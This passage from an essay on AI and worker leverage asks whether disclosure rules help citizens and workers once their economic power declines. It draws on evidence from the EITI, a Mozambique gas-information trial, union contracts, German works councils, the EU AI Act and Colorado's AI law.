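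*Evaluating the impact of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) on corruption* uses a weighted mix of other countries to estimate what would have happened in Zambia if it had not joined. Corruption fell significantly after Zambia joined, mostly in the early stages. The same method showed a marginal improvement in Trinidad and Tobago and none in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru. Another study compared members with non-members between 2002 and 2014 and found no significant difference in how their corruption scores changed.

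Fenton Villar found a more favourable result in 78 developing countries, 33 of which had committed to the EITI. He compared how members' and non-members' corruption scores changed between 2002 and 2016, giving more weight to non-members that resembled members in 2002 in income, aid, press freedom, corruption and other respects. Members' scores improved significantly more, especially those of the 21 countries that had fully complied.

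His index is better suited to comparisons over time than the indexes in earlier studies, but it still measures perceptions. A government might improve its reputation by joining the EITI while its officials went on stealing. The result for compliant countries is also weaker than it looks, because a government that starts to reduce corruption in 2008 is more likely to finish the EITI's process, and matching countries on their 2002 characteristics cannot correct for that. The EITI may well have reduced corruption a little in some countries, but the evidence does not establish a general effect.

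Evidence on living standards is even thinner, and nobody has shown that the EITI made ordinary households better off. One 2014 study found that resource wealth did less harm to average income in EITI member countries, but average income can rise while most people stay poor. *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative Been a Success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2016) reviewed 45 evaluations, whose findings on corruption conflicted, and the evaluation body 3ie has low confidence in the review itself.

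EITI membership may help a country attract aid and investment, so much of the pressure behind the initiative comes from foreign donors and investors. Citizens are then relying on outsiders' leverage, which works badly on governments that need neither aid nor foreign investment. Saudi Arabia and Russia have never joined. In March 2017 the EITI's board suspended Azerbaijan, an oil and gas exporter, for restricting campaign groups, and Azerbaijan left the next day.

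### News of gas in Cabo Delgado

A trial in Mozambique gives better evidence than any comparison of countries, because the people who received the information were chosen at random. Companies had found about 180 trillion cubic feet of natural gas off Cabo Delgado, the country's least developed province. In March and April 2017, Armand, Coutts and colleagues worked with the provincial government, charities and the local branch of the EITI to tell people about the gas (*Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, 2020).

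They randomly divided 206 communities into four groups:

- In 50 communities, only the local leader received the information.
- In 51, the leader and the citizens received it.
- In another 50, both received it and small groups of citizens also discussed how to spend future gas revenue. The district administrator received their conclusions.
- In 55, there was no campaign.

The campaign covered the size of the discovery and the revenue it might bring. It also explained people's rights under Mozambican law to information, local investment of some of the revenue, compensation for damage and priority for jobs. Because many villagers could not read, facilitators held meetings and actors performed a play about a family arguing over the gas. In 91% of the sampled households, at least one member attended.

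The researchers interviewed about 2,000 heads of household and the 206 leaders before the campaign and again later that year. They also observed what people did with real money, for instance by giving each leader funds to buy food for community meetings and recording how much he failed to spend on it. To measure violence, they used two international databases to count reported attacks within 5 kilometres of a community in the year after the campaign.

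Adding the discussions made no clear difference, so the table combines the two groups in which citizens received the information. Changes are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | No campaign | Change if only leaders were told | Change if citizens were told too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens who had heard of the gas | 67% | −0.3 (3.3) | +25.1 (2.3) |
| Share of the meeting money that leaders kept | 23% | +14.4 (5.3) | +0.5 (4.8) |
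| Citizens who had recently contacted a chief | 53% | +9.2 (3.5) | +2.2 (2.9) |
| Citizens who had attended a community meeting | 89% | +0.4 (2.2) | +3.9 (1.6) |
| Communities with a violent event nearby | 13% | −4.7 (3.5) | −8.5 (3.2) |
| Citizens recently involved in violence | 19% | −1.2 (2.6) | −5.2 (2.1) |

When only leaders received the information, they kept it to themselves and took more of the community's money. They also talked more to other politicians, and citizens offered more for a meeting with the district administrator, which the researchers treat as a sign that people were seeking favours. When citizens also received the information, they gave about 48% more to a community fund that the researchers partly matched, and felt slightly more heard by provincial and national leaders.

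The result on violence rests on few cases. Only seven of the 55 communities without a campaign (13%) had violence, so a few attacks more or fewer would change the estimate a good deal. The result survives a correction for the large number of outcomes tested, though several of the smaller effects do not. But violence may also have fallen where only leaders knew, and the difference between the two estimated reductions, 4.7 and 8.5 points, could easily be due to chance. The evidence that telling citizens reduced violence is therefore stronger than the evidence that telling only leaders did not.

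### What the villagers could withhold

The villagers had almost no economic leverage over the people who stood to profit from the gas. The gas lies under the sea, companies can extract it with few local workers, and a government can tax a handful of gas companies much more easily than a province of farmers. If the sceptic's argument is right, information should have helped the villagers little.

Communities did have some hold over their chiefs. They choose these leaders, although the ruling party can strongly influence the choice (Armand 2017, *On the mechanics of the political resource curse*). A chief allocates land and settles disputes among people he sees every day, which would be harder if they all thought he was a thief. But he faces no formal election and has no fixed term, and the campaign did not lead to more chiefs being replaced.

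Informing citizens did not make chiefs more honest than usual either. Where citizens received the information, leaders kept about the same share of the meeting money as leaders in places without a campaign. The public campaign did prevent the extra taking that occurred where only leaders learned of the gas. This matters for AI because some proposals would have companies report their AI use only to officials or auditors. A regulator with written duties is very different from a village chief holding cash, but the trial suggests that informing only the powerful can leave everyone else worse off than informing no one would.

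The fall in violence did not require concessions from the powerful, so it is weak evidence that publicity restrains them. Among citizens who received the information, the share who expected their own household to benefit rose by 7 percentage points from 69%, and Armand and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from peace are less willing to fight. Armed groups may also have found it harder to recruit in better-organised villages.

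These hopes rested on promises, because the government had not yet decided how local authorities would share in the revenue, and the trial ended long before there was any to share. An Islamist insurgency that began in October 2017 kept growing, and in March 2021 its fighters overran Palma, the town next to the gas project. TotalEnergies, the French company in charge, suspended work for years. Villagers thus had one form of leverage, because the government and the companies badly needed peace around the site. That need gives a government a selfish reason to inform people and share the money. But withholding peace is a terrible way to exert pressure, and the people who do it tend to be the first to suffer.

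### Soldiers and officials

The oil comparison is too optimistic about AI in at least one respect, because oil states still need many people to obey orders. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and output fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. He left the country in January 1979, and his government fell in February when the army declared itself neutral. Mahdavy had coined his phrase to describe Iran, but oil money could not save the Shah once oil workers and soldiers stopped working for him. If machines had run the wells and guarded the palace, neither group could have helped bring him down by refusing to work.

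Officials can also restrain a government that does not need taxpayers. Sigman, Harris and colleagues (2022) prompted government employees in Ghana and Uganda to think about oil revenue, and found that this did not generally make their attitudes more self-serving, although some Ghanaian officials responded badly. A survey cannot show how they would behave when handling real money. Still, if many officials keep their standards when oil revenue arrives, a government that replaces them with software loses people who might refuse to help it steal. Using software might reduce bribery, but whoever controls the software would decide what it does.

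### Customers at home and abroad

Oil states sell most of their oil to foreigners and buy weapons, machinery and often food from them. Foreign governments can therefore press them to govern better, as they do through the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). Foreign customers can also keep a bad ruler in power by buying his oil regardless of how he governs, so a state's dependence on outsiders helps its citizens only when the outsiders care how those citizens are treated.

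A highly automated economy might depend less on other countries. At present no country can make the most advanced AI chips alone, which gives several governments some leverage over others. If one country's machines could eventually supply everything it needed, including their own replacements, sanctions and aid would lose most of their effect. The comparison with oil states would then again be too optimistic.

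However, citizens of an AI-rich country are in a stronger position than those of an oil state as long as government revenue depends on their spending. Beblawi's definition requires the rent to come from abroad, and a Kuwaiti household could stop buying petrol without hurting the emir's budget. AI companies sell much of what they make to people and firms in their own countries, so a government that relied on taxing them would still want its citizens to have money to spend, at least until most sales were between automated firms.

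### Democracies that struck oil

Many oil states had weak courts, no free press and no competitive elections when they began earning oil money. The United States has long had all three, while China, the other leading AI power, does not hold competitive national elections. For established democracies, Norway is a fairer comparison than Kuwait. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. It saves its oil revenue in a public fund, and governments are meant to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year.

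This is good reason to think that rentier theory exaggerates the danger to countries with strong institutions. Their citizens start out with laws, newspapers and opposition parties that can turn a disclosure into a scandal, a lawsuit or a lost election. But Norway has continued to depend on its citizens' work and taxes. Most Norwegian adults have jobs outside the oil industry and pay high taxes on their earnings, so the government would be in serious trouble if they went on strike. Norway's institutions have withstood large oil revenues, but they have not been tested in an economy that could run without Norwegian workers.

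## Turning information into enforceable powers before leverage is lost

Norway had strong institutions before it had oil. Workers facing AI could likewise try to win rights while employers still need their labour. One can favour disclosure for this reason and still accept most of the sceptic's argument. If claims handlers learn what their insurer delegates to AI while a strike would still hurt it, they may be able to win a right that binds the insurer later, when it can run without them.

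### A five-year window

Suppose a group's leverage starts at 100 and halves every five years as AI takes over its work. The group needs leverage of at least 50 to get a binding rule, such as a law requiring employers to get staff representatives' consent before automating a decision, so it has five years. If a bill takes two years to pass, and the group has to keep up the pressure until the final vote, a warning in year three comes just in time, but a warning in year four leads to a vote in year six, when its leverage is down to about 44, and the bill fails.

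The general formula is

*latest useful warning* = *halving time* × log₂(*leverage now* ÷ *leverage needed*) − *time to legislate*

If leverage halves every three years instead of five, the warning has to come within one year. Allies can give the group more time. If leverage halves every five years but customers or a city council reliably add 15 points, the group needs only 35 of its own. It has that many for about seven and a half years, so it could still act on a warning that came after five and a half.

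The figures are invented, and nobody can measure leverage on such a scale. Leverage may also fall suddenly. Software that settles 95% of claims may leave a strike threat largely intact if the insurer still needs people for the rest, but the next version may end that threat within months. Figures on past use of AI would look reassuring until then, so claims handlers would need to know their employer's plans.

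Waiting for clear evidence is also risky. In the model, leverage has fallen by only 13% after one year, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a bad year for the industry. More than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, economists still disagreed about whether AI had caused the hiring gap among young Americans. A group that waits for such a dispute to end may miss its chance to act, but acting early could waste money and goodwill on a threat that never comes.

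Two years is optimistic for a legislature that has no scandal to respond to. Fung and colleagues recount that American financial disclosure improved mostly after crashes and frauds, and a slow loss of influence may never produce a crisis that forces lawmakers to act. Congress authorized regulators to set uniform accounting standards in 1934, but establishing an authoritative body to set them took about 40 years. By then, leverage that started at 100 would have fallen to 0.4. Contracts can be faster, as when Hollywood's writers and studios agreed on a new one within weeks in 2026. A group that can bargain that quickly could still use a warning in year four, when its leverage is 57.

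### Powers to go with the facts

Fung (2013), in *Infotopia*, argues that information should be available, understandable and proportionate to the danger an organisation poses. He also argues that society's political, social and economic structures must let people act on what they learn, a condition he calls "actionability" and thinks discussions of transparency neglect. Individuals need real alternatives, organised groups that can analyse the data and apply pressure, and a government that responds to the evidence those groups bring.

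Disclosure helps people only if they can act on it, so its value depends on reforms that have nothing to do with information. Publishing who pays for election campaigns helps voters little if only one candidate can win, or if the candidates take money from similar donors. Fung therefore advises people who want disclosure to support reforms that make elections more competitive. By the same reasoning, people who want employers to disclose how they use AI should also support laws that give staff some say over that use.

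His best example is home lending. Since 1975 American banks have had to report details of their home loans. In the 1980s community groups used the figures to identify banks that seemed to discriminate by race, protested against the worst and negotiated with them. Discrimination was already illegal, and regulators considered the groups' evidence when deciding whether to grant banks approvals, so a bank that ignored the protesters risked being denied an approval it needed. This is close to Fox's view that voice needs teeth. The example describes how the pressure worked but does not measure how much lending changed.

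Lawmakers or unions could attach several kinds of power to information about AI.

| Power | What the employer must do | What happens if it ignores the group |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Explain its plan and hear objections before deciding | It may face a fine or have to repeat the process, but can then go ahead |
| Bargaining | Negotiate in good faith | An authority can order it to negotiate, and staff can strike |
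| Consent | Get agreement, or win before a neutral panel | A court can stop the plan |
| Liability | Pay for unlawful harm | Those harmed can sue |
| Inspection | Open its files and premises to a regulator | The regulator can fine it |
| Share of ownership or revenue | Pay the group its share | The group can sue for the money |

Bargaining rights lose most of their value when workers can no longer credibly threaten to strike, because an employer can negotiate in good faith and still concede nothing. A right of consent can still give workers leverage, because delay costs the employer money even without a strike. Suppose an insurer that no longer fears a strike expects new software to save 12 million a year. If it needs its staff representatives' consent and a dispute would take six months to settle, the delay would cost it 6 million, so it should be willing to offer them up to that amount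 to agree at once. If the software would save 24 million a year, the same delay would cost 12 million. Better AI therefore makes a right to delay it more valuable even as it weakens the strike threat, as long as a court enforces that right. It also gives the employer more reason to lobby for the right's abolition.

Liability can help only where the law forbids the harm, and replacing a worker is usually legal. Inspection depends heavily on the inspector's powers and budget. The EU's AI Office has strong formal powers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets it inspect premises, make companies keep documents, and fine them for misleading answers. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day, compared with $500 a day for failing to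 report under New York's AI Labor Information Act. But the Office supervises only some AI systems, and most employers would answer to national authorities, which may have far fewer staff who understand AI.

### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America won its rules on AI by striking in 2023. Studios promised to disclose any AI-generated material they gave to writers and not to force writers to use AI tools (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). According to DLA Piper (2023), the union could also challenge the use of its members' work to train AI. Each studio also had to meet the union at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss its current and planned uses of AI.

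The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) keeps these protections until 1 May 2030 and adds a requirement that studios notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. If the union asks, the studio must also meet with the union to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

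The clause has large gaps. It covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for AI systems available to the public, so a studio could train its own private system on the same scripts without sending a notice. The clause also sets no deadline for the notice and applies when a studio "grants" a licence, so the union may learn of a deal only after the studio has signed it. It doesn't require the writers' consent or guarantee them any money.

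If a studio failed to send the notice, the union could take it to arbitration. The contract also preserves the union's right under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the AI rules. But the new clause only requires a studio to send the notice and attend the meeting, so the studio can refuse to pay without breaching it. The union could still challenge the training itself, or wait until the contract expires and threaten another strike.

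The union may have had less leverage in 2026 than in 2023. Most minimum pay rates rose by 13% over the three years of the earlier contract and will rise by about 11% over the four years of the new one. Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) mentions "industry contraction", and fewer productions mean that studios need fewer writers, regardless of what AI can do. However, prices were rising faster in the years before the 2023 deal, and the union chose to concentrate on its health fund, winning a projected $280 million in new contributions from the studios, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. It might have won more on AI if it had asked for less on health.

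Even so, the 2023 rules survived a negotiation in which the writers were probably weaker, which is mild evidence that a group can keep a protection with less leverage than it needed to win one. The new contract lets writers keep what they have until 2030. But if their leverage halved every five years, they would return to bargain with 57% of their 2026 leverage, and would find it harder to get anything they had failed to ask for.

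The contract's rules on streaming make better use of information. Writers receive "residuals", payments for the reuse of their work, and a bonus when a show's audience reaches 20% of a service's domestic subscribers. In 2027 the bonus rises from 50% to 75% of the residual. Major studios must now report their foreign and domestic revenue separately, and the industry continues to fund audits of these payments. A writer can use these figures to claim a specific sum. Studios would still owe it to her if none of them ever hired her again, but she would get nothing for scripts that AI wrote instead.

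### German works councils

Staff in most German workplaces with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which represents them separately from any union. The council is not allowed to call a strike, so its power comes almost entirely from the Works Constitution Act and the courts. That makes it a useful test of whether legal rights can replace the threat of a strike.

The council's powers vary with the decision:

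- The employer must inform and consult it in good time about planned technology and working methods. Since 2021 the act has mentioned AI by name and made it easier for councils to hire an expert on AI at the employer's expense. An employer that fails to inform the council risks a fine of up to €10,000.
- The employer needs its consent to introduce technology for monitoring staff's behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, which includes much ordinary office software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.
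- In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must try to reach an agreement with the council before a major restructuring. It can proceed without one, but the council can usually force it to compensate staff who lose their jobs. An employer that does not even try to agree may owe them additional compensation.

German law thus gives staff more control over software that monitors them than over software that replaces them. An insurer needs the council's consent to install a program that scores its claims handlers. It may not need consent for a program that settles claims without the handlers, because there may be nobody to monitor. The council can then demand information, slow the process down and obtain severance pay, but it cannot veto the job cuts. Even the right to withhold consent has gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that a council could not block an employer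 from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

Works councils appear to have smaller effects than their legal powers suggest. In 2022, the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on works councils and worker representation on company boards. They found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, although the evidence did not rule out moderate gains in pay, productivity and job stability. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. Another is that employers in countries with such laws already listened to their staff, so the laws changed less.

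A study of German workplaces in 2016 by Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that those with a council had less digital equipment on average, but councils seemed to encourage its use where many jobs were physically demanding. This suggests that whether councils resist or welcome technology depends on what it does for the staff. It is hard to be sure, because staff may elect a council when they fear what management is planning.

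Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues followed German workers from 1994 to 2014 and found that industrial robots did not increase existing manufacturing workers' risk of losing their jobs. Many moved to different work for the same employer. Manufacturing jobs disappeared because firms created fewer of them for young people. This pattern is poor evidence that Germany's works councils protected anyone. A works council could produce it, since it represents current employees and not people the company never hires. But American employers have no works councils, and they have also cut back mainly on hiring young people in jobs exposed to AI.

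Coverage is another weakness. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, but these include many of the largest, so councils cover around two fifths of employees. Staff must organise to use this right, so it will mostly benefit those who are already organised.

### The AI Act's duty to inform

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, gives workers a weaker right that will apply in all 27 member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, before an employer uses a "high-risk" AI system at work, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. High-risk workplace systems include those that screen job applicants, monitor performance, or help decide promotions and dismissals. Neither this right nor the German right of consent would normally cover a program that simply does a claims handler's job.

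The law firm Freshfields thinks it is unclear whether the duty stands alone or depends on other laws about informing staff. The European Commission's *Recital 92* suggests that the duty stands alone, because it explains that workers need this information where the conditions for existing consultation duties are not met. A recital explains a law's purpose but is not binding by itself, so a court may have to settle the question.

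An employer that ignores the duty to inform its staff faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. That is at least 1,500 times the maximum German fine for failing to inform a works council. But once an employer has informed its staff, it can disregard all their objections without breaking this rule. A German works council with a right of consent can do more to change a decision than workers elsewhere who have only a right to be informed, even if a far larger fine backs that right.

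The two kinds of right can still work together. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that national laws and collective agreements may protect workers better than the AI Act does. A notice under the Act could therefore alert a German works council to a system that it has the power to block. Staff in countries without such a power would need another way to use the notice, such as a strike or a discrimination claim.

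The duty has not started yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, but a regulation the European Union published on 24 July postponed it to 2 December 2027. The official reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. That may be true of the complicated duties on companies that build AI, but an employer hardly needs a technical standard to tell its staff what software it uses.

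In the timing model, a group loses about 17% of its leverage during a 16-month delay. The delay may also narrow the duty permanently. Systems already on the market or in use before the new date will be subject to the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Employers and suppliers therefore have an extra 16 months to introduce systems that may never have to comply.

### When disclosure is what remains

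A disclosure law can also replace a stronger one. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. Colorado scrapped the law before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

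*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes weakening such rules, reports that the replacement drops all three requirements. The main remaining duty is to inform people when automated technology has played a part in a decision about them. Someone who is refused can correct false personal data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. Many of the industries most likely to use such technology are exempt.

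If a company ignores these duties, the person it refused cannot sue under the new law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a rejected job applicant depends on one elected official's priorities and budget. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

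Disclosure didn't necessarily push out the stronger rules. The governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, legislators had tried twice in 2025 to amend it, and the US Justice Department had moved to join xAI's case against it. Without a compromise, Colorado might have ended up with no law. The new law also goes beyond disclosure, because human review can reverse a decision. But when companies and officials negotiated it, they kept the duty to inform and dropped the duty of care. Companies probably find disclosure easier to accept because they expect it to cost them less, which it does if it rarely makes them change what they do.

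Colorado and the EU both gave companies time to prepare, and in both places opponents used that time to weaken or postpone the rules. The same could happen to a rule passed now that takes effect only when AI reaches some published level, for instance when software makes more than half of an insurer's decisions on claims. Such a rule would be easier to pass, because companies that think this level is far off would have less reason to fight it and claims handlers would still have the leverage to win it. But as the figure approached 50%, insurers would have every reason to demand a repeal, and the handlers would have less power to stop them. Workers in this position may be better off with a modest power that applies immediately than with a strong one that starts in five years.

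### How long rights can last

The timing model so far covers only winning a right. Keeping one usually takes less leverage, because opponents have to get a new law passed. Suppose a group needs leverage of 20 to prevent repeal. Its leverage falls to 20 after about 11.5 years, so a right it won in year five lasts another six or seven. If an independent court and a constitution that is hard to amend reduce the requirement to 5, the right lasts until about 21.5 years in. Each halving of the requirement adds only five years. The right can last indefinitely only if the group's leverage stops falling, perhaps because people keep their votes, or if someone else has a reason to defend it.

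Groups can wait a long time for such a defender, as some Native American tribes did. In 1854 and 1855 the United States wanted land around Puget Sound, in what is now Washington state. The tribes there signed treaties that gave up most of it but reserved their right to fish in their usual places. They then lost nearly all their leverage, and by the 1960s the state was arresting their members for fishing. The federal government sued the state on their behalf, and in 1974 a federal judge ruled that the tribes were entitled to up to half of the fish that could be caught. When state authorities resisted, the judge took over management of the fishery. The Supreme Court largely upheld his ruling in 1979.

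The tribes had a tiny share of the state's voters and wealth, so economic power cannot explain their victory. They had a written promise, a court willing to enforce it, and a federal government that could overrule the state. They had also protested for years. The promised right lasted more than a century longer than the leverage that had produced it, although Native people who died before 1974 gained little from it.

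The Cherokee had treaties too. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia disregarded the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee gone, did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers drove them out. If we study only the rights that survived, we will overestimate how well rights last.

What exactly the law guarantees also matters. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to save part of the state's oil income in a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. When oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, leaving each resident with $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, but the state's supreme court ruled against them in 2017 because the constitution protected the fund and did not guarantee the dividend. A share of AI revenue would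 likewise need protection for the payments as well as the fund. Alaskans could still vote, and the size of the dividend has been an issue in later elections for governor and the legislature.

A sceptic can answer that courts and governments protected the Puget Sound tribes in a country that still needed its citizens. If AI systems under the government's control replaced the officials who carry out court orders, a ruling might have no more effect than the one Georgia ignored. A legal right would then let former workers document what the government had stopped doing for them, but not compel it to resume.

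That is a serious danger, but institutions also have their own reasons to enforce rights. A judge whose rulings the government ignores loses power, even if the case concerned people who could offer her nothing. State governments resist federal ones, and legislators resist presidents, partly to protect their own authority. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes using this kind of rivalry to control AI, by dividing authority so that people, governments, companies and AI systems check one another. The argument is conceptual and limited to liberal democracies with market economies, where rival institutions already exist.

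Such rivalry could protect former workers for a long time if no single authority controlled the machines that carry out orders. A court might need its own staff and systems to collect what an employer owes, and a works council or benefit fund might need money that the government could not cut off. People would have to set up these protections while they could still make governments agree, because governments have little reason to give up that control later, when fewer people can force them to.
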